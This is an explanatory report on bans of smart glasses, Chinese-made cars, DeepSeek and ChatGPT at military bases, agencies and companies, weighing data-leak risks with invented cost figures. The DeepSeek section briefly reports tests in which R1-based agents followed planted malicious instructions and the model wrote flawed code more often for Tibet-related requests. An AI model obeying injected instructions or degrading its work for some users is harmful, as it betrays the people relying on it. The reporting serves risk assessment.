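| The wearer starts Live AI, a running conversation about the surroundings | Sound and images during the session | Meta's servers, until the wearer deletes the session or Meta does | Contractors who label pictures |

The details about sound come from Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), and those about cloud storage from its help page *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. According to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*, Meta does not train its AI on photos and videos in the wearer's own gallery, but it does train it on what wearers show or say to Meta AI.

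The default settings on Meta's smart glasses now let the company collect more data. In April 2025, MacRumors reproduced an email in which Meta told owners that Meta AI could always use the camera unless they turned off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase, and that they could no longer opt out of having voice recordings stored. Task & Purpose dates the change to July 2024. Engadget notes that owners in the European Union can still opt out because privacy law is stricter there. Americans can only delete the recordings afterwards.

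### Do they record constantly?

Thayer wrote that constant audio and video capture is "a core feature" of AI glasses and that they transmit what they capture to outside servers. The second claim is true of anything that involves the assistant, which is the reason most people would buy the glasses, but not of ordinary photos, which go to the wearer's phone unless the wearer chooses otherwise.

The first half is an overstatement, going by Meta's documents. The microphones stay on to catch the wake word, but the camera works only when the wearer presses a button or the glasses detect a command. Meta tells shop staff in a question-and-answer sheet that the glasses do not listen continuously by default and that the wearer has to start a Live AI session for that. Thayer was more careful when he told Task & Purpose that the glasses are "only supposed to listen to that word", meaning the wake word,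 and that the wearer cannot know when they are recording. He also cited the common experience of talking about a product and then seeing an advertisement for it, but this is poor evidence because people also search for the things they talk about and forget the conversations that no advertisement followed.

Meta is describing its own product, but measuring the glasses' network traffic would test much of its account. Video at a modest one megabit a second comes to 3.6 gigabytes over an eight-hour day. All of it would have to pass through the phone or a Wi-Fi connection, and encryption cannot hide that volume. Constant audio would be easier to miss, because speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second amounts to only about 58 megabytes over the same period. To detect it, an assessor would have to compare the traffic on days of talk with the traffic on days of silence.

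Accidental recording is a better reason for concern. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, wearers at first had to say "Hey Meta, look and tell me" before the assistant would take a picture. In late 2024, Meta let the assistant infer from a question whether it needed one, so a misheard wake word can now produce a picture as well as a few seconds of sound. It is uncertain how often this happens. The error rates of smart speakers are a poor guide because glasses sit close to the wearer's mouth and are worn in much noisier places.

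It is also unclear whether bystanders can tell when the assistant is using the camera. A white light on the frame comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video, and Meta promises that it stays on throughout a Live AI session. UploadVR states that the light comes on whenever the camera captures an image, but MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) reports that current glasses show no indicator while AI analyses the surroundings. Meta's web page *Privacy, built in every pair* describes the light as a sign of capture "for your gallery", which is consistent with both accounts. A wearer could test this by asking the assistant to identify a plant and checking whether the light comes on.

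Thayer's claim may become true of later products. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, relays a Financial Times report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses that would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. One photo every five seconds would come to 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Executives have discussed leaving the recording light off. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings, but UploadVR explains that an AI model would analyse them and upload its analysis as text. An hour of uninterrupted speech takes only about 50 kilobytes as text, so the traffic measurement that would expose constant video today would probably miss these uploads.

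MacRumors reports that a software update could bring these features to glasses already on sale, so a test showing this year that the glasses do not record constantly might no longer be valid next year. Thayer's conclusion therefore still holds up fairly well once his facts are corrected. A wearer can prevent most accidental exposure by turning off "Hey Meta" and cloud storage. But a guard cannot check those settings by looking at the glasses, and Meta has already changed the defaults once on glasses people already owned.

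### Who sees the pictures

Thayer asked who has access to the data and "Who's watching?" Two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published part of the answer the same month. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told them they labelled images and clips from the glasses to help train Meta's AI, and had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker quoted by Business Standard (2026) thought the people in some videos did not know they were recording. Meta says it first filters the material, blurring faces and number plates, but the workers said the filter was not perfect.

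The most relevant detail for a military base is that the workers also saw bank cards and sensitive documents. An identity card or a maintenance sheet could reach them in the same way. Thayer made this point to Task & Purpose about guards who check IDs and medical staff who handle health records, whose work is neither classified nor public.

The number of such pictures from any one base is probably small. In an example with invented figures, 50 people on a base wear the glasses and each pair sends Meta two accidental pictures a month, or 1,200 a year in total. If Meta passes one in a hundred to contractors, they see 12 a year, and if one in twenty of those shows anything an adversary would want, they see fewer than one useful picture a year on average. A contractor would also have to recognise the picture's value and know whom to sell it to. A thief who broke into Meta's servers would get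 far more, because all 1,200 pictures would be there unless Meta had deleted them.

The people with access can also change without the wearer knowing. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the story, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. In the United States, owners sued Meta in March over its privacy advertising, and on 31 August their lawyers extended the case to bystanders recorded by the glasses. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Meta disputes the claims, which no court has yet ruled on.

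### What glasses add to a phone

Outside the secure rooms, nearly everyone on a military base carries a phone with a better camera than smart glasses have, so a rule against the glasses has to be justified by the risks they add beyond those of phones.

Most obviously, smart glasses add a hands-free camera at eye level. Meta advertises photos and video "without lifting a finger". A phone in a pocket can't photograph its surroundings, even if its assistant wakes by mistake. Glasses point at whatever the wearer is looking at, which in an office is often a screen or a document. An accident with glasses can therefore expose the document being discussed, whereas an accident with a phone usually exposes a snatch of the conversation.

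Colleagues also notice when someone holds up a phone, but with the glasses they have only the recording light to go by. Some people do not know what the light means, and Carleton University notes that European privacy regulators have criticised it as too small. Meta disables the camera if the wearer covers the light, but Engadget found companies selling accessories that block it without triggering the detection, and others offering to drill it out. In July 2026 Meta announced an update for its second-generation glasses that shuts off the camera if someone has tampered with the light. This protection matters most against a wearer who means to record secretly. It does little for an airman whose glasses record by accident after mishearing a word, because the light faces away from the wearer.

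The glasses' AI assistant can also read the text in a photograph of a hangar, name the equipment and translate the labels at once, work that somebody would otherwise have to do by studying the picture. That lowers the skill a spy needs, though the spy could also feed a phone's photos to the same software later. Software can also identify people from the glasses' images. In 2024 two Harvard students sent images from a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes, a commercial face search service, and identified strangers on the Boston subway. According to Meta's sheet for shop staff, the glasses have no facial recognition. *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), published in June by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the company had nevertheless put code for it in the accompanying phone app and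 removed it after protests.

### Is a dress rule the right tool?

The Air Force rule is a dress regulation, so it applies only to airmen in uniform, although the risk depends on where the camera is. It stops an airman from wearing the glasses to a petrol station in uniform, but not from wearing them on base on a day off. It does not cover contractors, families or visitors.

Other institutions have written rules that apply to a place rather than to particular people. New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*. DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, banned them for everybody and refused exceptions for prescription lenses, as SC Media's *DEF CON bans Meta smart glasses due to privacy concerns* (2026) reports. The Barnes commander went partway toward such a rule, but Thayer mentions only the wing's own civilian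 staff and service members, so a delivery driver might still be able to bring the glasses in.

The dress regulation still has advantages. Supervisors already inspect uniforms, so the Air Force could enforce the rule from the first day without new guards or lockers. Airmen don't have to work out which buildings are sensitive. The rule also addresses the habit of wearing smart glasses with prescription lenses. People who need glasses to see will not take them off at a doorway as easily as they would hand over a phone, and they must own an ordinary pair to comply with any rule. The dress rule makes them wear that pair all day.

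Enforcement is difficult because smart glasses look like ordinary glasses. The Air Force permits black frames, and many of Meta's are black, so a supervisor has to notice a small lens in the corner.

The Barnes extension may also affect people whom the uniform rule does not. Meta promotes the glasses to blind and partially sighted people, who can ask the assistant to read a letter or find a door. A civilian employee who relied on them would need an exception, and Thayer refers questions about medical devices to each unit's security assistant. The directive on medical devices in classified rooms does not cover an ordinary office on an air base.

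Banning smart glasses for everyone who enters sensitive bases would have matched the risk better than banning them for everyone in uniform. The Air Force could have done both, but at most bases only the ban on people in uniform applies.

### The Army's trials and the cost of refusing

In January 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told soldiers at a town hall that the Army was recording 1,000 hours of maintenance work through Meta's glasses. The Army plans to train an AI system on the recordings so that it could talk any soldier wearing the glasses through a repair. An Army spokesperson said the experiment uses the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, and tests whether the system can give step-by-step help comparable to a human expert's. Driscoll said, "We're not actually even sure it's going to work."

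Driscoll defended the approach by saying that the Army had tried to build something similar itself and "lit on fire a billion dollars". The result, he said, was so heavy that it pulled on people's necks. He did not name the equipment. His argument is that institutions that refuse a cheap commercial product usually still get a substitute, often a worse one at a much higher price. That is a reason to buy commercial hardware, but it doesn't bear on where the recordings should go. The Army could in principle negotiate different terms for storage and review from those an ordinary customer accepts.

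The public statements on the trial do not give the Army's terms. In a separate exercise at Fort Lee, Virginia, in 2025, Meta staff wore Aria glasses, a research model, while touring an Army training facility. They recorded maintenance work, the layout of the workshop and conditions such as lighting and noise. The Army invited that recording, which probably captured more than years of accidental activations would. The recording may well have been harmless, because a training workshop for trucks contains little sensitive information.

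Under the break-even test, two services could reach opposite decisions and both be right. In this invented comparison, p is the chance that a carried camera or microphone of any kind leaks something serious in a year. A ban on glasses removes only a fifth of that risk, because phones remain. At the fighter base, 50 people would wear the glasses, and each values doing so at $100 a year. At the workshop, the glasses save each of 100 mechanics 20 minutes a day over 220 days, and their time is valued at $50 an hour.

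| Invented figures | Personal glasses at a fighter base | Glasses for repairs in a vehicle workshop |
|---|---|---|
| L, harm from a leak | $5 million | $1 million |
| r, share of risk removed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C, yearly cost of the ban | $5,000 | $367,000 |
| Break-even chance of a leak | 1 in 200 a year | None: the ban costs more than it could save |

A chance of 1 in 200 is believable at a base that is receiving F-35s, but much less so at a recruiting office, where the Air Force rule also applies. The workshop result depends entirely on the 20 minutes. If the AI is useless, the Army loses almost nothing from the ban and has no reason to accept even a small risk, so a limited trial on an unremarkable vehicle is a sensible way to find out whether the AI helps.

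### The ICE memo

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, also banned the glasses on 18 August 2026. *Even ICE Thinks Smart Glasses Are a Privacy Liability* (Pero, 2026) quotes the memo in which its acting director, David Venturella, warned that such devices "could unintentionally capture, record or transmit sensitive information". This describes the risk more accurately than Thayer does. The memo applies to office staff as well as agents.

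According to 凤凰网科技's *智能眼镜遭遇隐私困境* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the New York Times report, ICE treats the glasses as body cameras and bars employees from wearing them in the "federal workplace". A Homeland Security spokesperson said that the department had always prohibited personally owned body cameras and unauthorised recording. The NSA had likewise applied an existing rule to the Furby, but the Furby could not record. Because ICE's rule applies to the workplace, it covers employees in ordinary clothes, unlike the Air Force's, but it does not cover visitors.

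The department does not object to the technology as such. *ICE Warns Employees Against Meta Smart Glasses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that it is seeking $7.5 million to develop its own glasses with biometric features for field agents. With its own glasses, the department could decide where the footage went and who reviewed it, but the people agents looked at would still have to guess whether the glasses were recording them.

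## Teslas in China, Chinese cars at foreign bases, and DeepSeek

The American rules on smart glasses depended on what the glasses could do, regardless of the maker's nationality. For cars and AI models, governments have often based their decisions on the supplier's country. China restricted Teslas in 2021, and the armed forces of several other countries have since restricted Chinese cars. In early 2025, several governments barred their staff from using the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

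A new car typically has outward-facing cameras, microphones and sometimes a camera in the cabin, satellite positioning, and a mobile connection that the maker uses to collect data and send software updates. The driver cannot leave it in a locker, but can usually park it outside the gate.

### China's limits on Teslas

The Chinese military barred Teslas from its complexes in March 2021. Two people who had seen the notices said the reason given was the cars' cameras (Reuters, *Tesla cars banned from China's military complexes on security concerns*, 2021). Officials had carried out a security review and worried that several of the cameras could record constantly, according to the Washington Examiner's summary of a Wall Street Journal report (*Chinese government restricting Tesla use over security concerns*, 2021). The limits also covered employees of government agencies and important state-run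 enterprises.

Many of the restrictions on Teslas were informal. In May, supervisors at two or more agencies in Beijing and Shanghai verbally told staff not to park Teslas in the compound, according to Gulf News' *In March, Tesla vehicles were banned from entering some military complexes*. In 2022, police in Chengdu moved Teslas away from parts of the city during a visit by President Xi Jinping. Weeks later, the authorities kept them out of Beidaihe, the resort where party leaders meet each summer, according to Fortune (2022).

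Local bodies applied the limits unevenly. *Smartphones on wheels*, a study of Chinese rules by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reproduces a 2023 news item about an airport in Yueyang that had put up a sign barring Teslas from its car park. Staff said that a parked Tesla can film its surroundings after the owner leaves, and that they turned away even employees' Teslas. The airport in Changsha, in the same province, had no such rule. Staff's reason would have been a good one outside a barracks, but it was weaker at a civilian airport, where most travellers carry a phone with a camera.

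Tesla denied using its sensors to spy and said that the cameras inside its cars were switched off outside North America, according to Fortune (2021). It also opened a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 to store data from Chinese roads. The data centre was better evidence than the denial because Chinese inspectors could get access to the data. But it could not prove that no other data left the country, and China's limits on Teslas stayed in place for about three more years.

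In April 2024 the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y passed a data security certification run by China's car manufacturers' association and its national computer emergency team. According to OSW, a certified car must detect at least 90 per cent of the faces and licence plates in its footage and make them anonymous. It must not collect personal data in the cabin unless the driver switches this on, and it must not send that data directly abroad. Beijing lifted its restriction on Teslas after the cars passed, according to AsiaOne's *US military bans BYD vehicles from strategic air base in Japan* (2026). It is unclear whether the army dropped its own ban.

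The certification mainly protects privacy. Blurring a pedestrian's face does not hide the radar mast behind them, so a pass is a better reason to admit a car to an office car park than to a missile base. In June 2024, a Chinese standards committee proposed a measure that would be more useful for bases. A single button would switch off all outward-facing sensors, and a sign on the car's exterior would show that they were off. A guard could then check the setting, which is impossible with a phone's location feature or smart glasses.

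### Chinese cars at other countries' bases

Britain has no central ban on Chinese cars at military sites. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that individual defence organisations might have stricter rules for electric vehicles at some sites (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2025). RAF Wyton, a defence intelligence base, was apparently one such site. Auto Express' *Chinese EVs banned from UK military sites over spying concerns* cites a newspaper report that staff there had to park at least two miles away if their cars had Chinese components.

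The British defence ministry's fleet of ordinary administrative vehicles included 2,292 from Chinese-owned makers in August 2026, up from 1,739 a year earlier, according to Forces News' *MOD accelerates procurement of Chinese vehicles for white fleet despite security concerns*. Stickers on some dashboards tell passengers not to connect ministry devices and to avoid conversations above "OFFICIAL", the lowest British classification. The ministry says it uses the cars for routine business and gives the same guidance for every make. Several sources told Forces News that Chinese vehicles are banned at some of the most sensitive sites, including the special forces bases at Poole and Stirling Lines.

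That combination is defensible, since a car on a London street can record little that a tourist couldn't see. But the stickers protect only passengers' conversations and the devices they plug in. The cars can still record where they go, and the routes of 2,292 ministry cars could reveal as much about the ministry's habits as soldiers' runs did on the Strava map.

Calcalist's *IDF bans Chinese vehicles from bases amid espionage fears* reports that the Israeli military first restricted parking for Chinese vehicles at a signals corps base in Tzrifin, then extended the restriction to all electric cars. Army Radio later reported a ban on Chinese-made cars at every base, but the army told reporters only that it was studying smart vehicles and would issue guidelines, according to The JC. In November 2025 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered Chinese-made cars removed, starting with those of officers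 in classified roles, according to Israel Hayom (2025). The Chinese embassy rejected the allegation of spying.

The Israeli order matters because the army had first tried modifying the cars. From early 2022, it issued Chery cars to officers with large families after disabling some functions of the onboard computers and "sterilizing" the media systems. Calcalist's *IDF to remove hundreds of Chinese-made vehicles over espionage fears* reports that the defence ministry later judged these measures insufficient and began collecting about 600 cars. The army declined to comment, so outsiders don't know whether it found a leak or only lost confidence in the modifications. At the time, military police were patrolling the headquarters compound in Tel Aviv in electric cars made by MG, another Chinese-owned brand.

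Poland wrote the clearest rule. Some bases were already turning Chinese cars away in January 2026, and one report suggested that a Tesla had been turned away too (Notes from Poland, 2026). In February the general staff barred Chinese-made vehicles from all protected military sites, citing a risk of "uncontrolled acquisition and use of data". Other private vehicles that can record position, images or sound may enter if the driver disables those functions, and staff may not connect work phones to any Chinese-made car (Notes from Poland, 2026). The rule does not cover the army's own vehicles, or military hospitals, libraries and other places open to the public, according to Help Net Security's *Poland restricts Chinese-made cars at protected military sites*.

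The last exemption is odd, because a sensor collects the same data whoever owns the car. The army may know its own vehicles well enough to trust them, but it has not published its reasoning.

Asked in parliament to justify the ban, deputy defence minister Paweł Bejda said it was based on advanced communications and sensors that can gather and transmit data, not only on the country of production. Bejda (2026) is only partly right, because sensors determine whether the rule applies to a car, but the country of production determines whether switching them off is enough. According to Associated Press (2026), the army is also looking for a way to let manufacturers apply for security clearance, which might one day replace the blanket ban. That would resemble China's treatment of Tesla.

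The American commander at Kadena Air Base in Okinawa banned cars made by the Chinese electric car company BYD from 26 October 2026. A spokesperson called the risk "unacceptable and unmitigable" but did not say what it was, according to AsiaOne. The ban covers staff, contractors, commercial vehicles and taxis, and the South Korean news agency Yonhap attributed it to cameras and sensors, according to Reuters' *US bans BYD from air base in Japan over security concern* (2026). Australia's defence minister said the same week that his country had made no such move, according to CNA's *Australia has not taken steps to ban Chinese EVs at bases* (2026).

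In Germany, local security officers decide which cars to restrict at each military site, and soldiers leave restricted cars outside and walk in. The defence ministry says it is not targeting particular brands or countries. But Der Spiegel found circulating lists that name Chinese models, according to Potter's *Germany Restricts BYD, Nio And Geely Cars At Military Sites*.

| Place | Does the maker's or factory's country decide? | What happens to other cars that can record |
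|---|---|---|
| Britain | Reportedly yes, at some of the most sensitive sites | The same rules of conduct apply to every make |
| Israel | Yes | One base restricted all electric cars |
| Poland | Yes, for private cars | They may enter with recording functions off |
| Germany | Officially no; lists reportedly name Chinese models | Local security officers decide |
| Kadena | Yes, but only for one brand | The announcement did not cover them |

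### The argument from the supplier's country

Supporters of these rules make much the same argument as the Chinese officials who restricted Tesla. They say the manufacturer can access the car remotely, its government can order it to cooperate, and no test today can show that next month's software will be harmless.

Norwegian tests provide the best public evidence of remote access. In summer 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, examined a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL. The Yutong bus had a SIM card through which the manufacturer could install software updates, and the VDL bus did not, according to AFP's *Chinese buses have major security flaw, says Oslo operator* (2025). Yutong could in principle stop its bus remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). The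 tests gave no evidence about whether Yutong would do this, and many Western cars receive updates in the same way.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. OSW interprets this as allowing the state to make a carmaker hand over data held abroad.

The United States has comparable powers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud providers to produce data they control when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data is stored in another country. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government direct such providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. Beijing therefore has reason to worry about an American company that holds images of Chinese streets, wherever the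 company keeps its servers.

The two systems differ in what a company can do when it receives an order. Microsoft fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland up to the Supreme Court, and the case ended only because Congress passed the CLOUD Act. There is no well-known Chinese case like it. A foreign security officer can therefore expect companies to resist some American demands publicly, but has no similar reason to expect this in China. That offers limited reassurance, because orders under Section 702 are secret.

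The problem of updates applies to every connected car. The word "unmitigable" makes the most sense if the Kadena commander was thinking of updates. Updates could also have undone the Israeli modifications to the Chery cars, if those cars could still receive them.

Only one of the argument's three parts, the legal duty, depends on the supplier's country. The country therefore affects who could obtain a car's data, but not what the car senses or sends.

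Chinese regulators also warn that combined data from millions of vehicles could reveal traffic around military units, a concern that Western statements rarely mention. China classes detailed maps that continuously cover more than 25 square kilometres as state secrets. As with the Strava map, inspecting one car would not reveal this risk.

### Objections

There is little public evidence of misuse. Potter notes that German reporting found no substantiated case of a car sending military data to Chinese intelligence. According to OSW, a Norwegian engineer, Tor Indstøy, recorded the traffic of a Chinese-made electric car and found that about 90 per cent of its outgoing communications went to China. The content ranged from basic voice commands to location. Data would also go to China if the maker were running an ordinary cloud service there.

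A more worrying case arose in Norway in September 2026, when the Home Guard used rental cars in an exercise in and around Oslo. Soldiers tapping on a car's screen found stored videos of who got in and out, where they drove and the codes they entered at gates. *Kinesiskeide leiebiler filmet forsvarsøvelse* (Balgaard and Rønning, 2026) reports that the rental firm belongs to the Chinese group Geely through Volvo Cars, and that the soldiers kept using the cars because they had few alternatives. At least two of the cars were from the Chinese brand Deepal, according to AFP's *Chinese Cars Squeal On Norway's Military; Norway Yet To Confirm* (2026). The Home Guard could not rule out that someone had passed the recordings on, but *Soldiers’ gate codes were captured by dashcams they forgot to switch off* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that there is no evidence the footage left the cars.

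The most immediate danger in Oslo was therefore local, because the next customer could have found the videos as the soldiers did, without any skill. A German or American car with a dashcam would have exposed the gate codes in the same way, so a ban on Chinese cars would not have removed this risk.

The lack of proven misuse does not show that the risk is small, but it means governments are acting on what the devices could do and on China's general record. RUSI's *'Don't charge your phone in Chinese electric cars', defence firms tell staff* (2025), a comment from a British defence think tank, defends arms companies' caution on this ground, citing the history of Chinese spying on their intellectual property. It does not claim that a car has leaked anything.

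Critics also suspect trade motives. China's foreign ministry accused Poland of abusing the concept of national security. Chinese brands took 8 to 14.5 per cent of new Polish car registrations in 2025, depending on the source. OSW recommends that tougher European rules also serve as industrial policy, by pushing Chinese firms to locate advanced services inside the EU. China's motives for restricting Teslas were open to the same doubt, since Tesla led Chinese sales of electric passenger cars in 2020. A mixed motive does not make a rule wrong, and a ban on parking inside a base is a weak form of protectionism because it affects few buyers.

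The objection about parts is harder to answer. A rule about Chinese-made vehicles covers a Tesla built in Shanghai but would miss a Chinese brand's car assembled in Europe. Geely also owns or part-owns Volvo, Polestar, Lotus and Smart, so a car's brand doesn't reliably show whether it has a Chinese owner. RAF Wyton's reported rule on Chinese components comes closest to addressing the concern, but few drivers know who made their car's modem. In 2024 the United States adopted a narrower rule, a phased ban on Chinese and Russian software and communications hardware in new cars, starting with model year 2027. It makes manufacturers responsible for tracing parts.

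A worked example shows when singling out one country makes sense. Suppose that 1,500 people drive connected cars to a sensitive base, 200 of them in Chinese-made cars. Parking outside takes each driver an extra ten minutes a day, 220 days a year, and their time is worth $50 an hour. The yearly chance that data from any of the cars does serious harm is p, and that harm would cost $50 million.

| Invented figures | Ban Chinese-made cars | Ban all connected cars | Extend the ban from Chinese-made to all |
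|---|---|---|---|
| C, yearly cost | $367,000 | $2.75 million | $2.38 million more |
| r, share of risk removed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 more |
| Break-even chance of harm | 1 in 68 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 6 |

A 1 in 68 chance is imaginable at a base with secret aircraft, but a 1 in 6 chance is hard to believe almost anywhere. The result depends on assuming that 13 per cent of the cars account for more than half of the risk. If the maker's country made no difference, both bans would break even at 1 in 15, and there would be no reason to treat Chinese cars separately. At an ordinary depot, where the harm might be $1 million, even the cheaper ban would not be worth its cost.

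### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The company also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone could download and run the model.

Governments moved quickly to restrict DeepSeek. On 24 January the US Navy told its members not to use it at work or privately, because of concerns about the model's origin and usage. NASA blocked it because the company's servers are outside the United States, and Texas barred it from state devices. On 31 January Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use the service, citing data crossing the border and possible leaks. In early February South Korea's defence, foreign and trade ministries were among those that blocked access from work computers.

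Australia gave the most careful reasons for restricting DeepSeek. On 4 February the head of its Home Affairs department ordered agencies to remove the company's products, applications and web services from government devices. She cited the extent of the data collection and the chance that a foreign government could demand the data in ways that conflict with Australian law. The minister, Tony Burke, said the app's Chinese origin was not the reason. Like Bejda's answer on cars, that is true only in a narrow sense, because the supplier's country determines which government can demand the data.

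These decisions needed less guesswork than the ones about cars. DeepSeek's own privacy policy stated that it stored users' data in China. Reviewers then found faults that would have been serious in a product from anywhere:

- Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.
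- NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that the iPhone app sent some data without encryption.
- Feroot Security found code on the website's login page that could send users' details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Researchers did not see it do so when they logged in from North America.
- South Korea's privacy regulator found that the app had sent data abroad without users' consent, including the text of their prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

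The South Korean regulator had suspended new downloads in mid-February. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April, and the app returned to the stores at the end of that month. Banning the app from government devices was clearly justified even before these findings, since staff could use other chatbots and lost almost nothing.

None of this applies to a copy of the model on an institution's own computer, because a file of weights cannot contact a server by itself.

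| How staff use the model | Where their prompts go | What the assessor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | Servers in China | Who can demand the data, which no user can limit |
| A copy on another company's cloud | That company's servers | The host's terms, security and national law |
| A copy on the institution's own machines | Nowhere, if the surrounding software is sound | What the model writes and does |

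A downloaded model also avoids the problem of updates. The file stays the same until its owner replaces it, so an assessor can test it for as long as necessary.

The remaining risk is that the model behaves badly. In September 2025 NIST's centre for AI testing reported that agents built on a version of R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In November the security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable R1 on programming requests. The model wrote code with severe flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary cases, and 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. An office that ran the model offline would still have received the flawed code.

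Few of the bans distinguish DeepSeek's model from its app. The South Korean ministries' blocks did so in effect, because blocking a website does not affect downloaded copies. Taiwan and NASA cited data leaving the country, a concern that does not justify banning offline use. Australia's wording explicitly covers web services, but it is debatable whether a downloaded file is a "product". The Navy's objection to the model's origin applies to every form of it. In December 2025 Congress took the same approach and told the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems, including copies that never connect to a Chinese server.

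The broader bans may still be right for software that writes code or controls other systems, given what NIST and CrowdStrike found. They look like an over-reaction for summarising documents on an isolated computer, because the downloaded model cannot send the documents anywhere and a person can check the summary. R1 was among the strongest models that anyone could download in early 2025, so banning every version did the most harm in offline offices, where the app could not have leaked anything. The supplier's country also accounts for only part of the risk. In 2026 the Pentagon applied the legal label of supply chain risk to an American company, Anthropic.

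## ChatGPT, Copilot and Recall at work

The governments that barred DeepSeek in early 2025 mostly worried about a foreign state. Two years earlier, company security teams had faced a simpler problem with ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, because their own staff were typing secrets into it. Security teams can't unplug a microphone to stop this, and a detector at the door won't find a chatbot used in a browser. Users also enter the information deliberately, to get useful answers.

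### What Samsung's engineers pasted

On 11 March 2023 the chip division of Samsung Electronics lifted its block on ChatGPT, because it wanted staff to keep up with the technology. It told them not to enter private information. According to Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality*, the company found three leaks in less than 20 days:

- One employee hit an error in a program that downloads equipment measurements from a database, and pasted in all the source code to ask for a fix.
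- Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it.
- A third recorded a meeting on a phone, turned the recording into text with an app from the Korean company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

Samsung first limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English. That would have stopped anyone from pasting in a whole program, but not from entering a confidential yield figure, which takes up fewer than ten bytes. An hour of transcribed speech is about 50 kilobytes, so entering it would have taken some 50 questions, enough to deter a careless employee but not a determined one.

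On 1 May Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools at one of its biggest divisions. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the company was concerned that outside servers would store the data staff entered, that this data would be hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. In a staff survey the month before, 65 per cent had said that such services posed a security risk. The ban covered company devices and internal networks, and employees who broke the security rules could be fired. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Samsung later called the ban temporary.

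The first two fears were plainly justified. The third depended on how the data would reach a stranger. OpenAI reserved the right to train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT, so a later model could in theory have reproduced Samsung's code. The chance was small. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that a model is much more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in its training data. A competitor would also have needed to guess a prompt that made the model produce the code.

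A software fault was the more likely way for one customer's data to reach another. In March 2023, the month of the three leaks, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of active subscribers to the paid version, according to CIO Dive. Samsung therefore had recent evidence that such exposure could happen.

The ban was a reasonable first response for a company with very valuable manufacturing data, but it did not address everything that had gone wrong. The meeting's contents had probably reached Naver's servers before anyone opened ChatGPT, and a rule that named only AI chatbots might not have covered the transcription app.

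### Bans by default

Several banks restricted ChatGPT before Samsung did. In February 2023, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* listed Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan Chase restricted the tool the same month.

Few of the banks that restricted ChatGPT seem to have assessed it in particular. Automatic restrictions on outside software blocked it at Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023). Deutsche Bank said its block was standard practice, not a judgment of the tool's usefulness. Bank of America added ChatGPT to a list of unauthorised apps after US regulators had levied more than $2 billion in fines over banks' use of unmonitored messaging apps. An unrecorded conversation about a client can be a legal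 problem for a bank even if it never leaks.

The technology and defence firms gave reasons closer to Samsung's. Apple barred ChatGPT and GitHub's coding tool Copilot because it feared leaks of confidential data. Verizon did not want to lose control of customer data and source code. Northrop Grumman, a weapons and aircraft maker, blocked ChatGPT because it shares nothing with outside tools until it has vetted them, though one employee had already been using ChatGPT for months. Amazon did not ban it but warned staff after noticing answers that resembled internal material. The resemblance is weak evidence of a leak, since a model trained on public code will often write something like a company's private code.

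An institution can block a tool by default without first working out what threat it poses, and the block causes little disruption while few people depend on the tool. ChatGPT was less than three months old when the banks acted. But nobody has to revisit such a block as the tool gets more useful. According to Cisco figures that OODA Loop relayed in 2024, 27 per cent of organisations had banned public AI tools at least temporarily.

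### What let the tools back in

The providers and their customers took the fears one at a time.

| What security teams feared | What changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trains on the data and spreads it | Contracts exclude business data from training | The customer has to trust the provider's compliance |
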